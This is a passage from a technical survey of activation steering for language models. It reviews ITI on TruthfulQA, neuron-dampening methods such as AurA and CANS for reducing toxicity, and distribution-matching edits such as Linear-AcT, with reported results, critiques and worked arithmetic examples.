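| Vicuna | Two-fold | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

The gains on Alpaca and Vicuna are large, but Alpaca's perplexity on web text rose by 43% and Vicuna's roughly doubled.

Under the 5% protocol, putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5, higher than ITI. Combining prompting with ITI scored 51.4. Fine-tuning on the same questions scored 36.1, but it slightly lowered cross-entropy because the researchers alternated it with ordinary training on web text. ITI barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy in this test (25.7% to 25.9%), while prompting raised it to 32.5%.

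ITI needs very little data. Li and colleagues varied the number of questions used to find the heads and directions, and truthfulness levelled off early. As the sample grew, the direction in the best head quickly became similar to the one from the full dataset. The score of 43.5 from 41 questions is about as high as the 42.3 that mass mean shift reached with ten times as many, though the intervention strengths may have differed.

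In a blind check on LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found that the GPT-3 graders slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness. Some of the answers in the paper show how the truth grader could be too generous. For example, one question asks for the surname of a software entrepreneur whose first name is Elon. The correct answer is Gasper. The unsteered model answered "Elon Musk", which the grader marked false. With ITI, it gave a short biography of Elon Musk, which the grader marked true.

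### Strength and "I have no comment"

The combined score rises and then falls as the strength increases. At low strengths, the model replaces some misconceptions with correct statements. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, LLaMA-7B normally answered that you get seven years of bad luck, but with ITI it answered that the pieces will break. At higher strengths, more answers are "I have no comment", and eventually the loss of informative answers outweighs the gain in true ones. At the strength used in the table, Vicuna already gave fewer informative answers, about 84% compared with 93% before steering (calculated by dividing its combined score by its truthfulness).

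The phrase "I have no comment" comes from the standard TruthfulQA prompt, which precedes every question and includes an instruction to give this reply unless completely certain. The prompt also includes an example in which this is the answer to "What is the square root of banana?" Steering towards truth can therefore succeed by making a ready-made evasion more likely. In the printed answers, LLaMA-7B originally named the AAA when asked which company "lets you save money and live better", but with ITI it replied "I have no comment".

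ITI also makes some correct answers wrong, because it applies the same shift whether or not the model was about to make a mistake. For example, LLaMA-7B correctly completed the name of a federal state in the Gulf as the United Arab Emirates, but with ITI it answered the United States of America.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by trial and error, according to how much users mind false answers compared with unhelpful ones.

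### Does it matter which heads are shifted?

To test head selection, Li and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, again using two-fold cross-validation and the best strength for each. The first shifted every head and got a combined score of 35.4, compared with 42.3 for the selected heads. Its best strength was only 5, and cross-entropy barely rose, from 2.16 to 2.19. The second trained a single probe on all heads together, then shifted the individual activation values with the largest probe weights, regardless of head. It made 55.3% of answers truthful, more than any other variant in this test, but many answers were uninformative, so the combined score was 39.2. Cross-entropy rose to 4.01, a perplexity of 55.

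Restricting the edit to whole heads therefore helped. But the researchers didn't try 48 heads picked at random, so their test can't show that probe accuracy is a good way to pick heads. A head may contain information about truth that the rest of the model never uses. Its probe would then be accurate, but shifting the head would do little.

Later work on other tasks suggests that this happens often. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) ranked heads by how well a probe on each could distinguish secure from insecure code, then measured the effect of disabling each of the top 256. For every type of security flaw, the correlation between a head's rank and its influence was close to zero. The most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th, depending on the flaw, so a selection of the top 48 would always have missed it. *COMPASS* (2026) applied ITI to mathematics,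 steering the heads whose activations best revealed whether an answer was correct. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes a different problem on an easy classification task, where hundreds of heads tied for the highest probe accuracy and the choice of 48 therefore depended on how the program broke ties. Ties are less of a concern on TruthfulQA, where the best probe on LLaMA-7B is wrong one time in six.

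### Worse prediction, better exam results

ITI made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting web text but, puzzlingly, better at MMLU, where accuracy rose from 35.71% to 40.16%. The gain is about two fifths of the unsteered model's margin over random guessing. The researchers used the directions and settings from TruthfulQA without further tuning. Accuracy also rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. In these two tests, the model had to prefer the right answer to a plausible wrong one that GPT-4 had written.

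Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU scores improved because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's in format and distribution. This is plausible because a shift learned at the end of question-and-answer texts could make a model better at choosing answers and worse at continuing other text, such as a recipe. MMLU tests only whether the right option is more likely than three others, while cross-entropy averages over every word of ordinary web pages, most of which don't answer a question. LLaMA-7B also had no instruction training, so its unsteered score may have understated what it had learned.

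Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) provide an indirect test in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. When they trained ITI on TruthfulQA, MMLU accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.5 points on all four models in their main results. When they trained it to reduce toxicity, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points on three of the four. ITI thus tended to help with exam questions only when it had been trained on questions and answers. Most of the rises are within the noise, and the intervention strengths may have differed between the two experiments. Even so, a higher MMLU score after training on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that ITI leaves general capability intact.

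### Later attempts to reproduce the gains

On newer models, ITI has had much smaller and less consistent effects. Skifstad and colleagues found that the combined score rose from 46.2 to 53.2 on Llama-3-8B and from 53.2 to 57.0 on Qwen-2.5-14B, but fell by 1 to 2 points on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B. In *REAL* (2025), ITI improved multiple-choice results on some models and worsened them on others, in one case from 40.2% to 24.5%. GPT-5 mini rated only 6% of one steered model's written answers as informative, and 26% of another's. Li and colleagues had reported 93% for a run on LLaMA-7B with the older grader, so this measure may depend heavily on the grader.

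*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ITI on six instruction-tuned models. The combined score rose on four and fell on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Without steering, the models already gave truthful answers 82% to 94% of the time, which left much less room for improvement than LLaMA-7B's 32%.

ITI helped most on Gemma 2 9B, mainly by making answers more informative. The share of informative answers rose from 73.2% to 90.9%, while the share of truthful ones rose only from 85.3% to 86.1%. On Llama 2 7B, truthfulness rose slightly and informativeness fell from 63.0% to 54.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to an increase in refusals, but in their table refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% of all answers, so the additional uninformative answers must have been something other than refusals.

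### What TruthfulQA measures

All of these results depend on TruthfulQA, a narrow test of "imitative falsehoods", errors that models pick up from human writing. *TruthfulQA* (2021) warns that a high score doesn't imply truthfulness in specialised fields, and *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

The multiple-choice version has a further flaw, which TurnTrout (2025) describes in *Gaming TruthfulQA*. He calculated that simple rules could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. For example, one can rule out two options that say the same thing in different words, because only one option is correct. The benchmark's developers responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. Models performed similarly on both versions, so the developers think past results are probably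 valid. The flaw matters little for ITI because its main score comes from written answers, and in the multiple-choice test Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers without showing the model a list of options.

*Safetywashing* (2024) raises the possibility that truthfulness benchmarks mostly track general capability. This is a serious problem for ranking different models, but less of a problem for evaluating ITI, because researchers compare the same model with and without steering.

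The wording of the answers is a bigger concern, because ITI learns from those answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the question as input, it picked out correct answers in the new version with 68.9% accuracy, and negation was the most useful feature. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that negation is often appropriate when a question rests on a misconception. But an ITI probe could reach part of its accuracy by detecting words like "no" and "not", and the difference in means would then include a push towards denial. Many of LLaMA-7B's steered answers are denials of this kind, such as "There is no single answer to this question."

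A direction that partly encodes phrasing should work less well on other datasets, and there is some evidence that it does. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA overfit and failed to generalise. In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (2024), a method built on ITI transferred poorly when trained on TruthfulQA but well when trained on TriviaQA. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 TruthfulQA questions on which their six features do little better than chance. Training ITI on that subset would help show how much of its effect depends on wording.

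## Dampening the neurons that respond to unwanted text (2022 to 2024)

Neuron dampening multiplies the outputs of individual neurons by factors below 1, so that the neurons responding most to toxic text contribute less. ActAdd, CAA and ITI instead add a fixed vector to many activations at once. Dampening needs only two unmatched sets of sentences, and developers can write the factors into the model's weights.

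### Expert neurons

The method grew out of an attempt to add topics to a model's writing. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, treated every neuron in a GPT-2 model as a classifier for a concept such as "bird". They collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences with the concept and a similar number without it, and recorded each neuron's highest response to any token in each sentence. They ranked the neurons by how well this number separated the two sets. The top-ranked neurons are the concept's expert neurons.

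To bring a concept into a text, they fixed the top $k$ experts at their average response to sentences containing that concept, whatever the model was reading. This works much like putting a passage about birds before the text, which makes words about birds more likely. With 60 experts fixed, GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 fixed, about 0.05% of the 414,720 neurons examined, the model just repeated "bird bird bird". The experts seem to respond to meaning as well as spelling, since the same procedure could steer the model towards either "lead" the metal or "lead" in a race.

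### Setting experts to zero, or halving them

Removing a concept was harder than adding one. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity by setting its expert neurons to zero, a method they called Det-zero. On MPT-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, zeroing a few experts reduced toxicity only slightly. Beyond about 2,000 experts, perplexity and toxicity both rose. A neuron fixed at zero gives later layers no information about the text, including information unrelated to toxicity.

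A gentler version, Damp, multiplies each of the top $k$ experts by the same factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Because some of the signal remains, the model tolerates edits to more neurons. On MPT-7B, the best combination of settings cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Suau and colleagues also damped randomly chosen neurons as a control, a test that is missing for ITI's attention heads. This raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the experts contribute to toxic writing.

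Damp's drawback is that the number of experts $k$ and the dampening factor $\alpha$ both need tuning for each model. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ was a reasonable compromise on most models, but the best $k$ varied.

### AurA: a separate factor for each neuron

AurA (AUROC adaptation) replaces the two tuned numbers with a formula:

1. Run the model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw comments, and record each neuron's highest response to each comment.
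2. Compute each neuron's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment produces a higher response than a randomly chosen non-toxic one.
3. Multiply the output of every neuron $m$ whose AUROC is above 0.5 by
$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_m - 0.5),$$
and leave the other neurons alone.

Suppose a neuron's responses are 3 and 5 on two toxic comments, and 1, 2 and 4 on three non-toxic ones. The toxic comment has the higher response in five of the six possible pairs of a toxic and a non-toxic comment, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A neuron that responds the same way to both sets scores 0.5.

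An AUROC of 0.8 gives a factor of $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, so the neuron keeps 40% of its output. An AUROC of 0.55 gives 0.9. A perfect classifier would get a factor of 0, but the smallest factors in the tested models were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9.

Here, "neuron" means any output of a linear layer in an MLP block, including the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. MPT-7B has 655,360 of them. Each is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a bias, $z_m = w_m \cdot x + b_m$, so multiplying $w_m$ and $b_m$ by $\alpha_m$ multiplies the output by the same factor. For example, with weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 1 and inputs of 3 and 1, the output is 6. A factor of 0.4 changes the weights to 0.8 and −0.4 and the bias to 0.4, and the output becomes 2.4.

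The comparison on MPT-7B shows why the factor has to vary between neurons:

| Edit | Neurons edited | Toxicity reduced by a factor of | Wikipedia perplexity | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.98 | – |
| Det-zero | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Over 1,000 | None |
| Det-zero | Best $k$ | 1.1 | +0.06 | $k$ |
| Damp, best $\alpha$ | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | Over 1,000 | $\alpha$ |
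| Damp, best $\alpha$ | Best $k$ | 2.3 | +0.92 | $k$ and $\alpha$ |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 | +0.34 | None |

Chance explains much of this pattern. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, give a formula for how far the AUROC of an uninformative neuron scatters around 0.5. With $N_{\text{src}}$ source and $N_{\text{tar}}$ target examples, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{src}} + N_{\text{tar}} + 1}{12\,N_{\text{src}}\,N_{\text{tar}}}}.$$

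With sets of 500 and 2,000 examples, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity has a standard error of 0.014, so about half of such neurons will score slightly above 0.5 by chance. AurA multiplies the output of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.514 by 0.97, which has little effect. Det-zero would set that output to zero, along with those of a huge number of similar neurons.

AurA removed less toxicity than the best version of Damp but also did less damage, so the table doesn't show that either is better. AurA's advantage is that it needs no search, but this also means it has no strength setting, so developers can't increase or reduce the effect.

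### What the formula takes for granted

AurA scores each neuron separately, so it misses neurons that indicate toxicity only in combination. If two neurons carry the same signal, it dampens both as if each were the only one. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, found an average AUROC of 0.55 for individual neurons on Jigsaw, compared with 0.63 for classifiers that read a whole layer. An average is weak evidence about the best neurons, which AurA edits most, but the result suggests that the information is spread across neurons.

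*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined models fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers identified up to 256 MLP neurons that push the output towards toxic words, then set them to their post-DPO activations in the original model. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. The result also supports dampening many neurons slightly, as AurA does, rather than removing a few.

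AurA also dampens only neurons that respond more to toxic comments. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the sets as well as one with 0.8, because it reliably responds less to toxic comments, but AurA leaves it unchanged.

Finally, AurA moves every output towards zero, which may not be a normal value for the neuron. Suppose a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 typically outputs 5 on toxic text and 3 on harmless text. AurA turns these into 2 and 1.2. The toxic response is now lower than the original harmless one, and the harmless response has changed too, although it needed no correction. The problem is worse when outputs are negative. If the typical values are −2 for toxic text and −4 for harmless text, they become −0.8 and −1.6, so harmless text now produces a higher response than toxic text did before. The harm is limited in the first layer of an MLP, because the next step of the computation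 turns most negative values into something close to zero, but not in the last layer, whose outputs go straight into the residual stream.

### Results on seven models

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on 5,000 RTP prompts with 25 continuations each. They counted a prompt as toxic if at least one continuation was, so their rates are much higher than in papers that score single continuations. Zero-shot accuracy is the average over five question-answering and common-sense tests, given without worked examples. Each cell gives the values for no edit, Det-zero with the best $k$, and AurA.

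| Model | Toxic prompts (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38.2 / 34.8 / 28.9 | 29.07 / 28.90 / 28.11 | 38.9 / 38.9 / 38.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 38.2 / 34.6 / 18.0 | 9.00 / 8.99 / 9.52 | 50.4 / 50.7 / 48.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 39.5 / 38.9 / 24.3 | 7.39 / 7.38 / 7.63 | 57.1 / 56.8 / 56.9 |
| MPT-7B | 33.3 / 29.0 / 18.7 | 5.98 / 6.04 / 6.32 | 47.9 / 48.2 / 46.6 |
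| MPT-30B | 39.2 / 34.1 / 24.0 | 5.72 / 5.78 / 5.98 | 55.2 / 54.6 / 54.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.9 / 13.1 / 21.8 | 5.98 / 7.92 / 7.96 | 52.9 / 48.9 / 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.0 / 10.3 / 17.3 | 6.24 / 6.78 / 6.96 | 57.2 / 56.9 / 57.2 |

AurA cut toxicity on every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. It worked better on harmless prompts than on toxic ones. With AurA, 49% to 68% of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

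The paper gives two different averages for the rise in perplexity on non-toxic text, 1.39 in a caption and 0.59 in the main text. The seven changes in its results average 0.44 and range widely, from a slight fall on GPT2-XL to a 33% increase on Llama 2. Perplexity on toxic comments rose far more, typically by almost 200 points, so AurA made toxic text much less likely without doing the same to Wikipedia text.

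On Mistral-7B, Det-zero cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity by 0.54, while AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 and raised perplexity by 0.72. On Llama 2, Det-zero also removed more toxicity than AurA, but it lowered zero-shot accuracy by four points. Both models use SwiGLU, an MLP design that multiplies the outputs of two neurons. Suau and colleagues suspect that this matters but did not investigate it. Many later open models use similar designs, so AurA's clear lead over Det-zero on the five older models may not hold on current ones.

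#### What the averages hide

The zero-shot averages combine gains and losses. AurA lowered accuracy on TriviaQA for all seven models, by as much as 15.5 points on Falcon-7B (from 38.2% to 22.7%). It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA for all seven, by 5.4 points on Falcon-7B, which offset part of the loss. Some of the drop on TriviaQA comes from the scoring. AurA made the answers wordier, and the test required an exact match, so "Baltimore" was accepted but "The Orioles come from Baltimore" was rejected. When Suau and colleagues also accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, the loss on Falcon-7B shrank to about 9 points, still nearly a quarter of its score.

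TriviaQA also accounts for most of Det-zero's loss on Llama 2, where accuracy on the benchmark fell by 17.2 points. On Mistral-7B it fell by 6.5 points with Det-zero and 2.6 with AurA, so Det-zero's better toxicity and perplexity figures on that model came with a greater loss of factual recall.

Human raters noticed a loss of coherence that barely showed up in Wikipedia perplexity. For each model, five annotators compared continuations of 100 prompts with and without AurA. They judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%, but they also judged it less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. Coherence fell most for Llama 2, with 50% of continuations judged less coherent and 7% more coherent.

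Suau and colleagues attribute part of the loss of coherence to polite continuations fitting abusive prompts less well. Percentages calculated from their breakdown of the ratings give this little support, since coherence fell in about 34% of the cases where toxicity fell and in about 31% of the others. Most of the incoherence therefore seems to come from the edit itself rather than from this mismatch.

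### Helpful and hostile instructions

Suau and colleagues also combined AurA with opening instructions to be kind or harmless, using Falcon-7B-instruct, a version of Falcon trained to follow instructions. The instructions alone cut toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and some made it slightly worse. AurA alone cut it by a factor of 2.20, and the two together by 2.35. The combination is a large improvement over prompting, as Suau and colleagues say, but only a small one over AurA alone.

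Instructions to write rude or hurtful text raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average. AurA roughly halved it, usually bringing it below the level of the original model without instructions. The exceptions were the instructions to be "unethical" and to be "foolish", and for one of these AurA lowered the share of toxic prompts only from 77% to 70%. Suau and colleagues point out that the Jigsaw comments don't necessarily cover these ideas. AurA can only find neurons for what its source set contains, and rude comments are a narrow sample of bad behaviour.

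### Single-unit methods of 2025 and 2026

Later methods still edit single units but select them differently. *SGM* (2025) applies AurA's factor to models that process images as well as text, and edits only neurons whose AUROC exceeds a chosen threshold. This avoids editing neurons that score slightly above 0.5 by chance, but the threshold must be tuned.

GAPS edits individual components of the residual stream in one layer. It selects those whose AUROC is at least seven standard deviations above or below 0.5, so it also uses components that are lower on toxic text. It assumes that each component's values are normally distributed within the source set and within the target set. At each token, it adds the difference in means only to components whose current value is more typical of the source set. For example, if a component is typically 5 on toxic text and 3 on harmless text, with equal spread,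 GAPS would change a value of 4.5 but not 3.2, whereas AurA would shrink both.

Fereidouni and colleagues combined GAPS with DSAS, the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, which adjusts a steering vector's strength to the text. They allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5% and the MMLU score to fall by at most 3%. On Gemma 3 4B, toxicity fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone. Selecting by AUROC lowered it to 2.06%, checking the current value to 1.26%, and doing both to 0.48%. On Qwen3 1.7B, however, toxicity was lower with the check alone (1.86%) than with both (2.32%), so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

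AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, edits at most 100 activations in the whole model. It needs matched pairs because it scores each activation by how often it is higher in the wanted example of a pair than in the unwanted one, or how often it is lower, whichever is more frequent. AUROC is the unpaired version of this count, since it compares every wanted value with every unwanted value. For example, if the unwanted values are 2 and 4 and the wanted values are 3 and 5, pairing them in that order makes the wanted value higher both times, but swapping the partners makes it higher only once. Comparing all the values gives three out of four, regardless of the pairing. AUSteer then scales the chosen activations up or down in proportion to their scores, so it can amplify as well as dampen.

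In AUSteer's toxicity test, which used Perspective, the better of its two versions scored 89.7 on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 83.5 for ITI and 84.6 for CAA (higher is better). On Gemma 2 9B, all methods scored about 99. The main results don't include perplexity for the detoxified models. They include tests of common sense and mathematics, but the researchers steered towards correct answers in those tests, so the scores don't measure how removing toxicity affects general capability.

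#### Neurons that read and neurons that write

All of these methods select units by how they respond when the model reads toxic text. Shaik and colleagues object that detecting toxicity and producing it are different functions, and that suppressing the units that detect it can harm a model's understanding of language. Their alternative, EigenShift, edits only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into word scores. It splits the matrix into directions, finds those that are more active when the model is producing toxic words, and shrinks them.

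They report a 58% reduction in toxicity, a "minimal" perplexity increase of 3.62, and a score of 60.37% on their own measure combining the two. If all three figures describe the same model, the formula for the score implies that perplexity rose by nearly 60%, which is a large increase. The 3.62-point increase is also well above the 2-point limit that Suau and colleagues set for the methods they compared with AurA.

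Better evidence for selecting neurons by what they do to the output comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*. Their source set consists of 500 toxic continuations written by the model itself, in which another language model has marked the toxic words. The control set consists of the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages, and there is no target set. Each neuron $j$ gets the factor

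$$\alpha_j = 1 + c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda}.$$

Here $g_j$ measures how much amplifying the neuron makes the marked words less likely, so it is negative for neurons that promote them. $F_j$ measures how strongly scaling the neuron changes the model's predictions on the control set, $\lambda$ is a constant that prevents extreme values, and a limit on the total predicted change determines $c$. Suppose two neurons both have $g_j = -1$, but the denominator is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. With $c = 0.4$, the factors are 0.6 and 0.9. The second neuron matters more for ordinary text, so CANS changes it less. For toxicity, CANS keeps all factors between 0.25 and 1.75.

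Wu and colleagues also retested AurA. Capability in their table is the average score on a reasoning test, an instruction-following test and MMLU. "Gradient only" is a simpler variant of CANS that selects neurons by $g_j$ and scales them all equally.

| Model | Measure (%) | Unsteered | AurA | Gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toxic prompts | 37.3 | 21.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
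| | Capability | 36.5 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Toxic prompts | 19.2 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| | Capability | 74.5 | 73.0 | 72.8 | 75.0 |

The AurA result on Llama 2 nearly matches the original. On both models, selecting neurons by their effect on the output produced most of the further reduction in toxicity over AurA. Accounting for the control set then restored the lost capability. CANS had some advantage in this test because its toxic examples were continuations of RTP prompts, the same kind of text used in the test.

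Suau and colleagues expected AurA to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent. When Wu and colleagues used it to make models refuse harmful requests, the success rate of attacks fell to 0%, but capability fell from 69% to 12% on Llama 3 8B and from 74% to 14% on Qwen3-4B. Models this impaired are unlikely to answer even harmless requests usefully. AurA had little effect on false answers to TruthfulQA. CANS reduced these from 17.8% to 0.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 32.5% to 29.8% on Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues suggest that marking a few words in each answer may not give enough information about false statements, which depend on what the model knows.

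## Matching the whole distribution of activations (2024 to 2025)

ActAdd, CAA and ITI add the same amount to an activation whatever its value, which changes its average but not its spread. This is a problem if the activation's spread also differs between wanted and unwanted text. Suppose an activation takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on three toxic sentences and 0, 0.5 and 1 on three harmless ones. The averages are 2 and 0.5, and adding the difference of −1.5 turns the toxic values into −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their average now matches the harmless one, but two of the three values lie outside the harmless range of 0 to 1.

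Rodríguez and colleagues raised this objection in 2024. A model's later layers are trained on the values that earlier layers normally produce, so unusual values may weaken the steering and damage the model's other abilities. When the researchers compared Gemma 2 2B's activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences, they found that the standard deviations differed as well as the means. They proposed a transport map, a function that moves the source activations so that their whole distribution resembles the target's. The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.

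### Matching means and covariances

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, worked out which affine maps remove a difference between two sets while changing the activations as little as possible. An affine map multiplies an activation vector by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant vector. If the two sets only need the same average afterwards, the smallest edit (measured by squared distance) is to add the difference in means. This proof provides a justification for ordinary steering vectors, because a linear classifier can't tell two sets apart better than chance once their averages are equal. Other classifiers still might, as in the example above, where the rule "below 0 or above 1" picks out two of the three shifted toxic values.

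Singh and colleagues then required the covariance matrices to match too. A covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how each pair of activations varies together. With means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_b$ for the source and target sets, the map is

$$h \leftarrow W(h - \mu_a) + \mu_b, \qquad W = \Sigma_a^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_a^{1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_a^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_a^{-1/2}.$$

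For a single activation, $W$ is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. In the example, $W$ is 0.5, and the toxic values become 0, 0.5 and 1. If both sets follow normal distributions, the map is also the optimal transport map between them.

To test the two edits on toxicity, the researchers fitted them to the last layer of GPT-2 Large, using the activations at the final token of toxic and non-toxic Jigsaw comments. As the model generated each token, their main version edited that layer's activation vector only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. A variant edited every vector. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic RTP prompts and scored them with Perspective.

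| Edit | Applied to | Toxic (%) | Perplexity of the output | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean | Vectors near the toxic average | 16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean | All vectors | 11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance | Vectors near the toxic average | 9 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean and covariance | All vectors | 3 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Matching the covariance removed more toxicity than matching the mean alone, but a mean shift on all vectors did nearly as well as the selective covariance edit. The mean shift gave slightly lower perplexity on WikiText-2 and slightly higher perplexity on the output. DExperts, an earlier method that adjusts each prediction using two additional fine-tuned models, did better overall than any of these edits, with 2% toxicity and an output perplexity of 27.2. Singh and colleagues point out that their edits need no fine-tuning.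 They suggest that the edits did worse partly because they were fitted to final tokens but applied at every step.

Applying the covariance edit to all vectors raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 22.6 to 54.0, so they left this version out of their main results. The map only guarantees a good match for toxic text, and the small example suggests why it might harm other text. It multiplies each value by 0.5 and subtracts 0.5, so the harmless values 0, 0.5 and 1 become −0.5, −0.25 and 0. This halves the differences between them, which later layers may need. A mean shift also moves harmless values but keeps their differences, which fits its much smaller effect on WikiText-2.

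Whether matching the covariance helps seems to depend on the behaviour. Singh and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict people's professions from the activations for short biographies, and measured how far accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. With activations from Llama 2 7B, the typical gap was 0.143 without an edit, 0.139 after matching the means and 0.085 after matching the covariance as well. Overall accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. In a similar test on dialects in tweets, the two edits reduced bias about equally.

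### Linear-AcT: sorting instead of pairing

GPT-2 Large's residual stream has 1,280 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has about 820,000 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred or thousand sentences. Linear-AcT, the main method in the 2024 paper by Rodríguez and colleagues, treats each activation separately and needs only two numbers for each.

Optimal transport is simple for a single activation. The best map sends each value in the source distribution to the value at the same percentile of the target distribution, so the source median goes to the target median and the 90th percentile goes to the 90th percentile. In symbols,

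$$T = Q_b \circ F_a,$$

where $F_a(x)$ is the share of source values that are at most $x$, and $Q_b(p)$ is the target value below which a share $p$ of the target values lie. If there are equally many examples in both sets, this amounts to sorting each list and matching the lowest value with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on.

Sorting therefore supplies the matching that unpaired data lack. It matches the values of each activation separately, so a toxic sentence might be matched with a harmless sentence about a bridge for one activation and with one about football for the next. These pairs of sentences don't need to make sense, because the matching is only meant to align the two distributions.

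Storing a complete percentile map for every activation would take too much memory, so Linear-AcT approximates it with a straight line:

1. Run the model on $n$ source and $n$ target sentences. For each activation, average its values over the tokens of each sentence. This gives $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the source set and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for the target set.
2. Sort both lists in increasing order, and write the sorted values as $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$.
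3. Choose the slope $\omega$ and the constant $\beta$ that minimise $\sum_i \big(b_{(i)} - \omega a_{(i)} - \beta\big)^2$.
4. When the model runs, move each value of the activation towards $\omega a + \beta$.

With $m_a$ and $m_b$ as the two averages, the solution to step 3 is

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a.$$

The source values 1, 2 and 3 deviate from their average by −1, 0 and 1, and the target values 0, 0.5 and 1 deviate from theirs by −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The numerator is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so $\omega = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$. The line maps the source values exactly onto the target values.

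Implementers should use the formula from the version published at ICLR in 2025. In the 2024 preprint, Rodríguez and colleagues put the target's squared deviations in the denominator instead of the source's. In the example, that would give a slope of 2 and a constant of −3.5, so the toxic values would become −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and their spread would double instead of halving.

The sorting step is essential because the slope depends on how the examples are paired, even though the difference in means does not. If the harmless values stayed in the order 1, 0 and 0.5, the formula would give a slope of −0.25, and the highest toxic value would become the lowest. The average slope over all possible orders is zero, which would map every value to the target average and erase whatever information the activation carried.

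#### What a line cannot match

A line can change the centre and width of a distribution but not its shape. If the target values were 0, 0 and 3, the best line would have a slope of 1.5 and send 1, 2 and 3 to −0.5, 1 and 2.5. These values have the right average but are evenly spaced, unlike the target. The fitted slope is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the original's, multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. That correlation is 1 when the shapes are the same and lower when they differ, so with different shapes the edited values vary somewhat less than the target. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations have a single peak, so a line is a reasonable approximation, but it would fail for distributions with several clusters.

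Treating activations separately also ignores how they vary together. Suppose two activations each have the same distribution on toxic and harmless text, but they rise and fall together on toxic text and move in opposite directions on harmless text. Linear-AcT would leave both unchanged, while the covariance map of Singh and colleagues would change them.

### Strength, range and the order of fitting

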